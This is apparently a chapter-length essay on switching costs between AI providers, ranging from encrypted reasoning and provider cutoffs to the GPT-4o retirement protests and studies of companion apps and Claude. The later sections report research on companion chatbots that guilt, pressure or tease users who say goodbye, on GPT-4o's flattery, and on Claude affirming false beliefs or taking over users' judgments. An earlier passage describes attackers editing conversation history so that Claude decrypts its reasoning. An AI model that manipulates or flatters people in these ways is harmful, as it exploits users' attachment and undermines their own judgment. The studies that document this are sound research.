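Some of the agent's information about the double bookings may be on the team's computers in a form the team can't read. Early model services took in text and returned text, so a customer who kept both had the whole conversation. Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) describes how that has changed. Earendil develops agent tools, so it has a business interest in the matter, but it lists specific changes.

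The first item is the reasoning that models write before they answer. Customers pay for this text, but the large providers return the full text only in encrypted form. The customer's software stores the encrypted block and sends it back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. A customer may also get a readable version. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, this is a summary written by a different model, and many Claude models leave it out unless the customer asks for it.

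Long tasks create a second kind of sealed material. When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in at once, software replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI's *Compact conversation* describes a service that does this on request. Earendil objects to compacted context that only the original provider can decrypt. If the three hours of work on the double bookings is recorded only in such a summary, a new agent has to start again.

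Web searches also leave gaps. When the provider runs the search, the customer sees citations and perhaps a list of links, but not the full text that the model read. A new agent can open the links, but the pages may have changed. Earendil also lists encrypted messages between an agent and its helper agents, and references to files or conversations on the provider's servers. Another provider can't use these references if the team hasn't saved the content itself. Earendil says OpenAI's Responses interface stores responses by default for at least 30 days, and Google's Interactions interface for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier.

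Storing the conversation on the provider's server lets the customer send less data with each request and makes it easier to reuse earlier computation. Encryption lets OpenAI return the model's reasoning to customers who don't want it stored. Earendil accepts that this is better for privacy than storing the reasoning on the server, but notes that the provider can still read it and the customer can't.

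Anthropic restricts how customers reuse Claude's reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts to extract Claude's reasoning, and warns that the resulting models can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Some attackers edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. Accounts created since 31 August 2026 therefore get an error on several models if they change what came before a block of reasoning, and on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the rule covers every account. On most of these models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it, which also keeps a leaked transcript from exposing private information. But honest customers who shorten their own conversations have to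 adapt, and Anthropic offers its own compaction service as a replacement.

The distillation argument is a good one for sealing reasoning. It is much weaker for search results, which other people wrote.

Losing the reasoning probably does little harm. When an account sends reasoning that it isn't entitled to use, Anthropic's service drops it, and the next response may be slower and use more tokens (the units of text that customers pay for). According to Earendil, Anthropic also tells customers to remove old reasoning when they switch between Claude models, so a team can lose it without changing provider. Losing the only record of what the agent found is worse, but a team can prevent that by keeping the original messages. Cloudflare's *Sessions* describes storage in which the agent reads a summary of the older messages while the originals stay in the database. For searches, the team can give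 its agent a search tool that records every passage it returns.

### What open protocols carry across

The team is in a better position with the connectors that agents use to reach the bug list and the test servers. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a standard way to connect to outside data and tools, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries*. Once someone writes a connector for the bug list, any agent that supports the protocol can use it. Without a standard, three providers' agents and ten tools could need 30 separate connectors, but with the protocol there are only 13 pieces of work, because each agent and each tool needs to support it once.

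The protocol standardises the connection but not the work that passes through it. It doesn't pass on which explanations the old agent ruled out or why a developer rejected last week's fix. The team still has to decide what each new agent may access or change. A different model may also use the same tool differently, for instance by closing a bug report that the old one would have left for a person to check.

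A shared format for conversations doesn't necessarily help with the encrypted parts either. Open Responses (2026), a specification for messages between software and models, includes an item for compacted context that must contain an encrypted string of up to about ten million characters. Any program that follows the specification can store the item and pass it on, but that doesn't enable another provider to read it.

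Several tools now transfer half-finished tasks between agents. Batchu's company, Speakeasy, sells one that opens a recorded task in Cursor, Codex or Claude Code, with the recent context. Reinstate, an open-source tool, offers structured handoffs between Claude Code and Codex. These descriptions come from the tools' makers. Such tools can transfer only what someone recorded in readable form, which is another reason to keep full transcripts.

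### Agents that do the moving

A team with capable agents might not need to worry about most of this, because the agents could do the moving. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make this argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* about systems of record, such as payroll software and customer databases. Companies rarely replace these systems because somebody has to transfer years of data, redo the settings, update recurring payments and tell everyone concerned. The work is laborious, but it is easy to check whether it succeeded, for example by seeing whether a payment went through. Agents can match the old fields to the new ones, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. As the cost of such work falls towards zero, lock-in that came only from the labour of moving disappears.

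They also expect agents to make multi-homing easier. A person or company can keep a presence on several services at once, with an agent passing information between them, and so never has to set a date for switching from one to another.

Some evidence suggests that agents can cope with untidy exports. Wang and colleagues asked 15 people to download their data from companies including Amazon and Google, and had agents predict what each person would buy next on Amazon. The agents' top five suggestions included a real purchase 86.6 per cent of the time with Amazon data alone, and 90 per cent of the time with Google data added. The agents could combine records from two companies that had never agreed on a common format. But the researchers had first converted the exports to remove identifying details, and a poor shopping suggestion matters far less than a lost booking.

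The argument is easier to assess if we split the switching cost *s* into parts. Suppose moving the booking team's work takes $20,000 of labour, $4,000 of checking, and $10,000 for new contracts and for security reviews that the hotels require, so *s* is $34,000. If the rival is better by $2,000 a month and the team looks 12 months ahead, the gain is $24,000, which is less than *s*, and the team stays. If agents cut the labour to $2,000, *s* falls to $16,000 and the team moves, so agents can break lock-in even when switching still costs money.

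Checking could cancel much of that saving. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues mainly that as machine work gets cheaper, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. If the developers had to spend $13,000 rather than $4,000 checking what the agents moved, *s* would be $25,000 and the team would stay after all.

Catalini and colleagues expect some kinds of lock-in to remain because there are two things agents can't move: context that the old system won't export and other parties who refuse to change. The first applies to sealed summaries and hidden search results. The second applies to any system that several companies rely on together. The booking team could switch agents immediately, but if the hotels' own agents work through the old provider's platform, the hotels would have to agree to a new arrangement.

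They are less clear about regulation. They list keeping up compliance among the chores that agents can take over, but they also use it as an example of what keeps customers with a payroll provider. Both can be true, because an agent can prepare the tax filings, but a company also wants to know who will answer to the tax office, and pay, if the filings are wrong. An established provider has a record of controls and of recovering from errors, and a new provider still has to build one.

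The team's trust in the old agents similarly doesn't carry over to the new ones. After a year, the developers know that the old agents can update a library unsupervised but make mistakes with time zones. They don't know such things about the new agents, so they will probably review every change for a while, even if the files moved smoothly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is theoretical, so it can't show how large these remaining costs are, and they may vary greatly between a booking website and a bank.

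### When the provider leaves

Providers can also decide to drop a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a start-up that sold an AI coding tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported that the main reason was news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned limited computing capacity. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that the purchase was unconfirmed and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent.

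Windsurf soon found other companies that could supply the older Claude models, according to the news roundup *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, but it still lacked the new Claude 4 models. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity and Anthropic had refused. Hirschman's threat of exit works when the seller wants to keep the customer. Windsurf couldn't use that threat against Anthropic, and its complaints didn't restore its access.

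A larger case followed in 2026, when SpaceX bought Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, in a $60 billion deal that closed in August (Shah and Kalia, 2026). On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because of earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. It gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about two and a half months, but would not supply its future models during that time.

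The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) observed that losing OpenAI's models would hurt Cursor less than it might have, because Cursor's new owner has its own AI laboratory and already offered its Grok 4.5 model on every Cursor plan. The developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor were in a weaker position, since the notice they got was set by a contract they had never seen. European switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, so they would not obviously help developers whose provider stops supplying them.

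Some developers could get around this by connecting their own OpenAI account to Cursor, though some of its most convenient features depend on models that Cursor supplies (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). Using a tool that offers several companies' models is a form of multi-homing, and it protects users well when one supplier withdraws. It helps less when the tool changes owners, as Cursor did, or is reported to be about to, as Windsurf was, because several suppliers may then object to the new owner.

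Access can also depend on rules beyond a team's own contract. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reported that from 20 November OpenAI would screen outside services that give users direct access to its models, and that an Anthropic policy due on 12 November clarified which people and businesses the company's regional restrictions cover. A team that reaches a model through an intermediary could therefore lose access if it breaks its own contract or if the intermediary loses its supplier's approval.

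Two and a half months is probably enough for the booking team to choose another model and have the old agents write down the state of every open task. It might be too short for a company whose customers or regulators must first approve a new supplier. Notice is also much more useful to a team that acts on it early, because the team can no longer use sealed summaries once the old provider stops decrypting them.

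### Open weights as a fallback

A model with open weights removes this risk, since the team can keep running its copy whatever the developer decides. The team needs a good enough model, someone with the skill to run it, and hardware, which it can rent. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a large scale, using computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One of its assistants handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, a delivery company that also uses Chinese models, had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore has no contract with Airbnb to cancel, but it also has no obligation to help the company.

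These details come from a report that the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in November. The chairs consider such use a danger and warn that once these models are established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record).

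The warning is based on Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. A House committee called their products a threat in 2012, but American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying them because they were cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay to have them removed.

The comparison with Huawei fits the country better than it fits any one company. To replace Huawei equipment, a carrier must buy new hardware and send crews to install it. A company can replace Qwen by loading another model on the same computers. Adapting and testing the new model could take weeks or months, but the company still has the customer-service records it used to adapt the old one. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy is harder because, as the chairmen found, much of their use is difficult to track. They also found that no American open model was competitive at the price and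 performance companies wanted. If that remains true, a company forced to give up a Chinese model would have to pay more, accept a weaker model or return to a provider that can cut it off.

Open weights don't protect against a ban, either. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported that American legislators were considering limits on government purchasing, and that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to its leading models. Under Chinese restrictions, American companies could keep using the copies they already had, but those models could slowly fall behind. It makes sense for the booking team to keep an open model in reserve and test it from time to time, preferably along with a second model from another country in case the law changes.

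### Testing a handover

The team can only find out whether its records are good enough by trying them. Earendil proposes exporting the session, cancelling the old provider's access, and seeing whether a new provider's model can continue from the export. The new model must understand what happened, but it doesn't have to produce the same words. *What should survive when you change AI tools* describes a similar test, a "cold handoff", in which a fresh session gets the project's records but none of the earlier conversation. The handoff may fail because nobody saved a decision, or because the new session read the wrong project or didn't find the right file.

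The booking team could try this with the double bookings by giving the same records to a fresh session with the old provider, to the new provider's agent, and to a developer who hasn't worked on the problem. If none of them can tell which explanations the old agent ruled out, the records are inadequate. If only the new provider's agent fails, the change of provider is the more likely cause. If only the developer fails, the team can change provider but may not be able to do without AI on this task. Agents' results vary between attempts, so the team would need to repeat the exercise with several tasks.

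Earendil also asks whether a person can later explain why the system acted as it did, and whether the user can find and delete every copy on the provider's servers. The double-booking test wouldn't show either. The new agent might fix the fault while the old provider still held a copy of the guests' names.

Developers have an advantage here because they already record most changes and the arguments about them. In *Owned AI*, Zinner (2026) imagines an organisation whose contract with an AI vendor ends on a Friday. On Monday, the software team can still reconstruct its reasoning from the repository. The policy team has all its finished documents but can't explain why they were written as they were, because the sources, rejected suggestions and reasons for approval were all in conversations with the vendor's assistant. To avoid this, the policy team would need to record its sources and decisions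 in its own files as it works, which takes time every week and seems unnecessary until the contract ends.

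## The retirement of GPT-4o

Good records are enough for a team that only needs a capable model to continue its work, but they help less when people want a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users came to like its warm, chatty manner. When OpenAI withdrew it, they could take their transcripts and memories to a rival, but no rival could offer them GPT-4o.

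### Two withdrawals

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no notice period, as the software developer Willison (2025) pointed out. Accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5, and old chats opened in the new model. Users protested on X and Reddit, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

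The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan, and said usage would determine how long it stayed. By 12 August it was available on every paid plan, but people on the free plan did not get it back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported Altman's pledge to give "plenty of notice" before removing it again.

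In September, users could still select GPT-4o, but it no longer answered every message. ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the switching is meant to handle signs of acute distress, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. But people who relied on GPT-4o for comfort probably wanted it most in sensitive or emotional conversations.

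On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on business and education plans could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused the company of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice. A Chinese translation, *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), lists the movement's demands: restored access, release of the model's text weights and a public apology. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

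### What the protesters wrote

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from the first nine days of the protest. About 13 per cent showed dependence on GPT-4o for work and 27 per cent showed emotional attachment, including 6 per cent that showed both. Nearly 60 per cent fitted none of Lai's categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28 per cent of them, so the percentages are less reliable for users than for posts.

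Lai also wanted to know why disappointment turned into demands about rights. Lai used one word search to score each post from 0 to 3 by how strongly it described a loss of choice, with 3 for words such as "forced" or "imposed", and another to find claims about rights, consent or users' say in decisions. Such claims appeared in about 15 per cent of posts that scored 0 to 2, but in 52 per cent of those that scored 3. The language of grief and friendship did not increase in the same way. This fits the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people resist when someone takes away a freedom.

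Lai says this is only an association. Of the 31 posts in the top group, 16 made rights claims. Both measures come from the wording of the same post, so someone who already saw the matter as one of rights may have written "forced" for that reason. Lai also had no comparison group of users who lost the model gradually or still had a choice.

Wu's much larger sample contains 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 40 per cent gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and 48 per cent made a demand.

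| Reason | Share of posts with a reason | Selected demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | Explanation and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% | Restored or continued access | 42% |
| Users' rights | 29% | An end to rerouting and similar changes | 21% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | More control over the choice of model | 20% |
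| Wider public or ethical values | 25% | Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Preservation or independent use, including open weights | 4% |

*Figures from Wu, rounded. A post could count in more than one row.*

More of these posts asked OpenAI to explain itself than asked for the model back, and only 1 per cent asked for compensation or similar redress. But people who post under #keep4o mostly want to keep GPT-4o, so the sample can't show how many GPT-4o users objected. A language model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts. So far Wu has checked only the labels for reasons, by comparing those that five models and one person gave to 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good. The figures for demands are less certain because nobody has checked them this way.

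Attachment may also vary by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) sorted 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. The sample is small and mostly from X, so it is weak evidence about Japanese and English speakers in general, but it suggests English posts alone could understate how attached users were.

### Attachment to one model

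Few protesters wrote about switching to another service. Alternatives were the main subject of only 2 per cent of the posts Wu classified, and Lai also found few accounts of switching. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

This attachment is a switching cost, but unlike the others, it doesn't come from missing data, so an import tool can't reduce it. It also ties users to a particular model, so when OpenAI retires that model, even users who stay with the company feel the loss.

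Suppose a user values GPT-4o's manner at $15 a month, but a rival to ChatGPT is worth $10 a month more to them in every other respect. Switching would take time and effort that they value at $60. While OpenAI offers GPT-4o, the rival is worth $5 a month less overall, so the user stays. Once GPT-4o is gone, the rival is worth $10 a month more, and a user who looks 12 months ahead would gain $120 for $60 of effort. Retiring GPT-4o therefore removed one reason for the people who liked it most to stay with OpenAI.

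Work habits can produce a similar loss. Some people in Lai's sample said they had spent a lot of time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their routines around it. One, who used it as a partner in a creative business, called the sudden removal "a huge blow".

### Why protest worked only once

In Wu's daily counts, posting peaked during the second protest, around the retirement in February 2026, rather than during the successful first protest in August 2025. The number of posts therefore can't explain why OpenAI gave in to protesters the first time.

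The threat of users leaving probably explains more. In August, OpenAI changed the default for everyone overnight and could not yet know how many people would leave. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some subscribers were already cancelling. Reversing the decision was fairly easy because OpenAI still ran GPT-4o for developers through its API, which connects their software to its models. Restoring it only on paid plans also gave people who liked it a reason to subscribe.

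By January, OpenAI had the usage figures that Altman had promised to watch, and it wrote in its retirement notice that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). With so few people using GPT-4o daily, OpenAI had much less to lose by refusing their demands. Protest fails under that condition in the game by Clark and the Golders. Those users also could not get the same model elsewhere, so cancelling would punish OpenAI without getting them what they wanted. Without cancellation figures for both periods, this explanation remains an inference.

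The 0.1 per cent figure also makes GPT-4o's following look smaller than it was. It appears to be a share of all users, although only paying customers could select the model. If 5 per cent of users paid, for example, the same number of people would be 2 per cent of those who could select it. Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025) put ChatGPT's users at more than 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1 per cent of that is 700,000 people a day.

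Most people never use the model menu. Before GPT-5 arrived, fewer than 1 per cent of free users and 7 per cent of Plus users chose a reasoning model on a given day, according to figures from Altman that Willison quoted. This inertia raised GPT-4o's usage while it was the default and lowered it afterwards. The people who still selected it in January were probably those who would miss it most.

The August protest had a lasting effect. OpenAI wrote that the feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a friendlier style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes may have satisfied people who wanted a more pleasant assistant, leaving fewer to protest in February, but they could not satisfy those who wanted GPT-4o itself.

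### Safety reasons for withdrawing it

In its notice, OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models had improved and few people still used the old one. It did not mention safety, but it had reasons to worry about it. In April 2025 it had reversed an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and agreeable. That August, as Wu recounts, it listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In October it added a section to its rules for model behaviour that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

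*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models on 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. All three models scored between 8.7 and 8.9 out of 10 for empathy. For recognising a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.4 and GPT-5-mini 9.2. The gap was much wider in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, where GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 in the early exchanges and GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o scored higher for avoiding unsafe advice, at 9.7 against 9.3.

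Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its responses varied more. That is possible, but their test can't show that users were wrong about what they had lost. An automated system from Michael Keeman's own company scored the responses, and no human clinicians checked the scores. GPT-5-mini, the model they tested, is smaller than GPT-5.2, which most users had moved to. A score for empathy may also miss the humour or rhythm that made someone enjoy talking to GPT-4o.

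Users' strong attachment to GPT-4o makes their protest hard to interpret. A person it helped through a depression and a person who had withdrawn from friends to talk to it might write the same post. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for withdrawing the model even against its users' wishes. It had a much weaker case for doing so in 15 days, because it had sold access to GPT-4o for about six months after naming emotional reliance as a problem, and an abrupt ending could harm someone who relied on the model.

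### Notice, fixed versions, paid access and weights

The easiest remedy would be longer notice. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice for its o3 model and 30 days' for GPT-4.5. It makes a firmer promise to developers, committing to at least six months' notice for generally available models in the API unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Yet on 14 October 2026 it announced that the last dated text versions of GPT-4o would leave the API three months later, on 14 January 2027, and its list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter notice.

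Advance notice mainly helps people who use a model for work, because they can test a replacement and rewrite their instructions. It helps less for people who are attached to the model, though one user in Lai's sample wished for a chance to say goodbye. Naito proposes gradual rollouts and keeping the old model available for a short time alongside the new one.

A fixed version would protect users from changes made under the same name. OpenAI already offers developers dated versions, but as of August 2026, Wu found none that matched the later GPT-4o in ChatGPT. A user in *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complained that the dated versions did not behave like the one people had built on. Keeping a version unchanged also preserves its faults. If OpenAI had promised never to alter the flattering version of April 2025, it could not have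 corrected the flattery.

Dated versions are retired too, but developers can often switch to another provider. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread about retirements from the API, one developer talked about moving to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models rather than customising an OpenAI model again. Another had already found a new supplier of synthetic speech. They needed a model for a particular job, so they could leave more easily than someone who wanted Rui.

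Continued paid access would have suited both the workers and the people attached to the model, and it existed from August to February. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists the costs of keeping an old model as customer support, evaluation, safety monitoring and computing capacity. A higher price could cover them, but a company that charges people extra to keep a companion has a reason to encourage the attachment. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date, but this is unlikely to be practical for one person with a $20 subscription.

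Releasing the weights is the only one of these remedies that OpenAI could not later take back. Volunteers or small companies could run GPT-4o for people without the hardware, but OpenAI could no longer correct the model or switch a suicidal user to a safer one. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to refuse. When it retired GPT-4o, it said that ChatGPT's voice and image features used a similar base model, so releasing even the text weights might help competitors copy products it was still selling.

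Ninety days' notice and a dated copy of the version they knew would probably have been enough for most people who used GPT-4o for work. Users who were attached to it needed lasting access, through a subscription or open weights, but they are also the users for whom emotional reliance is most worrying.

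## Companion apps at the moment of goodbye, and what user ratings miss

OpenAI sold GPT-4o as a general assistant, but some users became attached to it anyway. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell attachment, offering AI characters that act as friends, partners or confidants. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking. Some users say goodbye before closing the app, as they would to a person, which lets the app reply before they leave.

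De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined those replies in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked how common goodbyes are, using records from two chatbots and an earlier experiment. Between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations included a goodbye, and the share was higher in longer conversations.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers sorted all 1,200 by hand.

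They found six manipulative tactics, and some replies used more than one. The most common tactic, in 34 per cent of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In 21 per cent, the character implied that it would be hurt if the user left, and in 20 per cent it pressed the user to answer a question. In 16 per cent, it hinted at something worth staying for. In 13 per cent, it refused to let the user go, sometimes by describing physical restraint, and in 3 per cent it carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

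The share of manipulative replies varied widely by app: 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 27 per cent on Character.ai and 14 per cent on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average without Flourish, and including Flourish lowers it to 31 per cent.

Flourish shows that a companion can accept a goodbye. It was the only one of the six apps that sold no paid extras, which fits the idea that apps manipulate users to make money. But Chai sold extras and carried advertising, and its rate of manipulative replies was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether developers had asked for these replies or the models had learned them in training.

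The audit used simulated users with new accounts or fresh chats, so it shows how the apps respond to someone with little or no chat history. It can't show how often real users get such replies, or how a character responds to someone who has talked to it every night for a year. Most of the recorded conversations contained no goodbye, so the rate per conversation must be lower than the rate per goodbye.

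### Curiosity, anger and good manners

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave by pressing a button or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, imagined that they used the app, and rated how likely they would be to quit it.

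| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
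| Hurt at being left ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

*Averages from De Freitas and colleagues, rounded. The neutral reply was worded slightly differently in the two experiments.*

All five tactics kept people longer. The hint worked best, and the researchers report that it raised the number of messages by up to 14 times. That ratio is large partly because at least three-quarters of people who got the neutral reply sent nothing more.

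After the chat, participants rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained the reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why the hint kept people talking. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, probably because angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. The remaining experiment tested only the hint, with 1,160 people. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

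De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent the person was polite about it. One participant reassured the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough". Others called it creepy. An angry reply is a complaint, which is a form of what Hirschman calls voice, but a company that counts messages would record it as engagement.

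People who read the blunter replies were more inclined to quit, mainly because they recognised the replies as manipulative. Replies that suggested restraining the user or pressed for an answer also put people off because they sounded hostile. Readers rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but it made them no more likely to say they would quit. A company that tracked only cancellations might therefore drop the pleading and keep the hint.

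None of this amounts to lock-in. People stayed an extra 82 seconds after the hint, with a button on the screen that let them leave. If that happened every night for a year, it would add up to about eight hours, but nobody has tested whether people learn to ignore the hint. The experiments show that software can delay the end of a conversation. They didn't measure whether anyone cancelled a subscription or found it harder to cancel, so they leave open whether software can keep a person from giving up the app.

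### When users ask for the steering

People in the farewell experiments had already said they wanted to leave, so a reply that held them back was easy to recognise as pressure. Influence is harder to notice when people have asked for it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

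They call a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Suppose a user is having trouble with a partner. After hearing one side, Claude might confirm that the partner is manipulative, which could leave the user with a false belief. It might tell the user to put self-protection ahead of repairing the relationship, which could replace the user's own value judgment. Or it might write a harsh message that the user sends unchanged, which could go against the user's values.

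A transcript rarely shows what users truly value or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of the ratings checked were within one level of the human rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

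Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. At a hundred million conversations a day, the rate for false beliefs alone would mean about 76,000 severe cases. Moderate or severe cases occurred in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but less than 1 per cent of those about software.

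The study also found severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, with statements such as "I can't get through my day without you". Some users asked whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person's support from family, friends or professionals had broken down. These people would find it hard to do without AI even if switching providers were easy.

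### What a thumbs-up can't report

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

Approval fell below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgment and regretted it. In one summary, users who had sent messages Claude drafted said, "I should have listened to my intuition." But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it gave higher ratings than average. They didn't know that anything was wrong, so they had no reason to complain.

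This matters because ratings are the easiest way for most users to tell a company that its product has a fault. Companies also use people's preferences to train their models, often through a preference model, a program that learns from human choices to score a chatbot's answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 made-up prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgment. When it picked the best of up to 32 answers, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Training with this preference model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't correct it either.

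Even honest and well-informed ratings could miss a fault this rare. If users gave a thumbs-down in every severe case of false belief, Claude's overall approval would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic would have to look at those conversations separately, which would require already knowing what to look for.

These users may have been right to be pleased, though. People often defer to doctors and lawyers, and someone who is bad at writing difficult letters may be wise to let Claude do it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not in itself disempowering, and suggest that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Anthropic stresses that users actively sought this guidance and usually accepted it without objection.

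The data can't show how often deferring was sensible. The ratings cover whole conversations, people who leave ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The regretted messages show that deferring sometimes went wrong. But users may give a thumbs-up whether they delegated wisely or were misled, so high approval is weak evidence of whether deferring was sensible.

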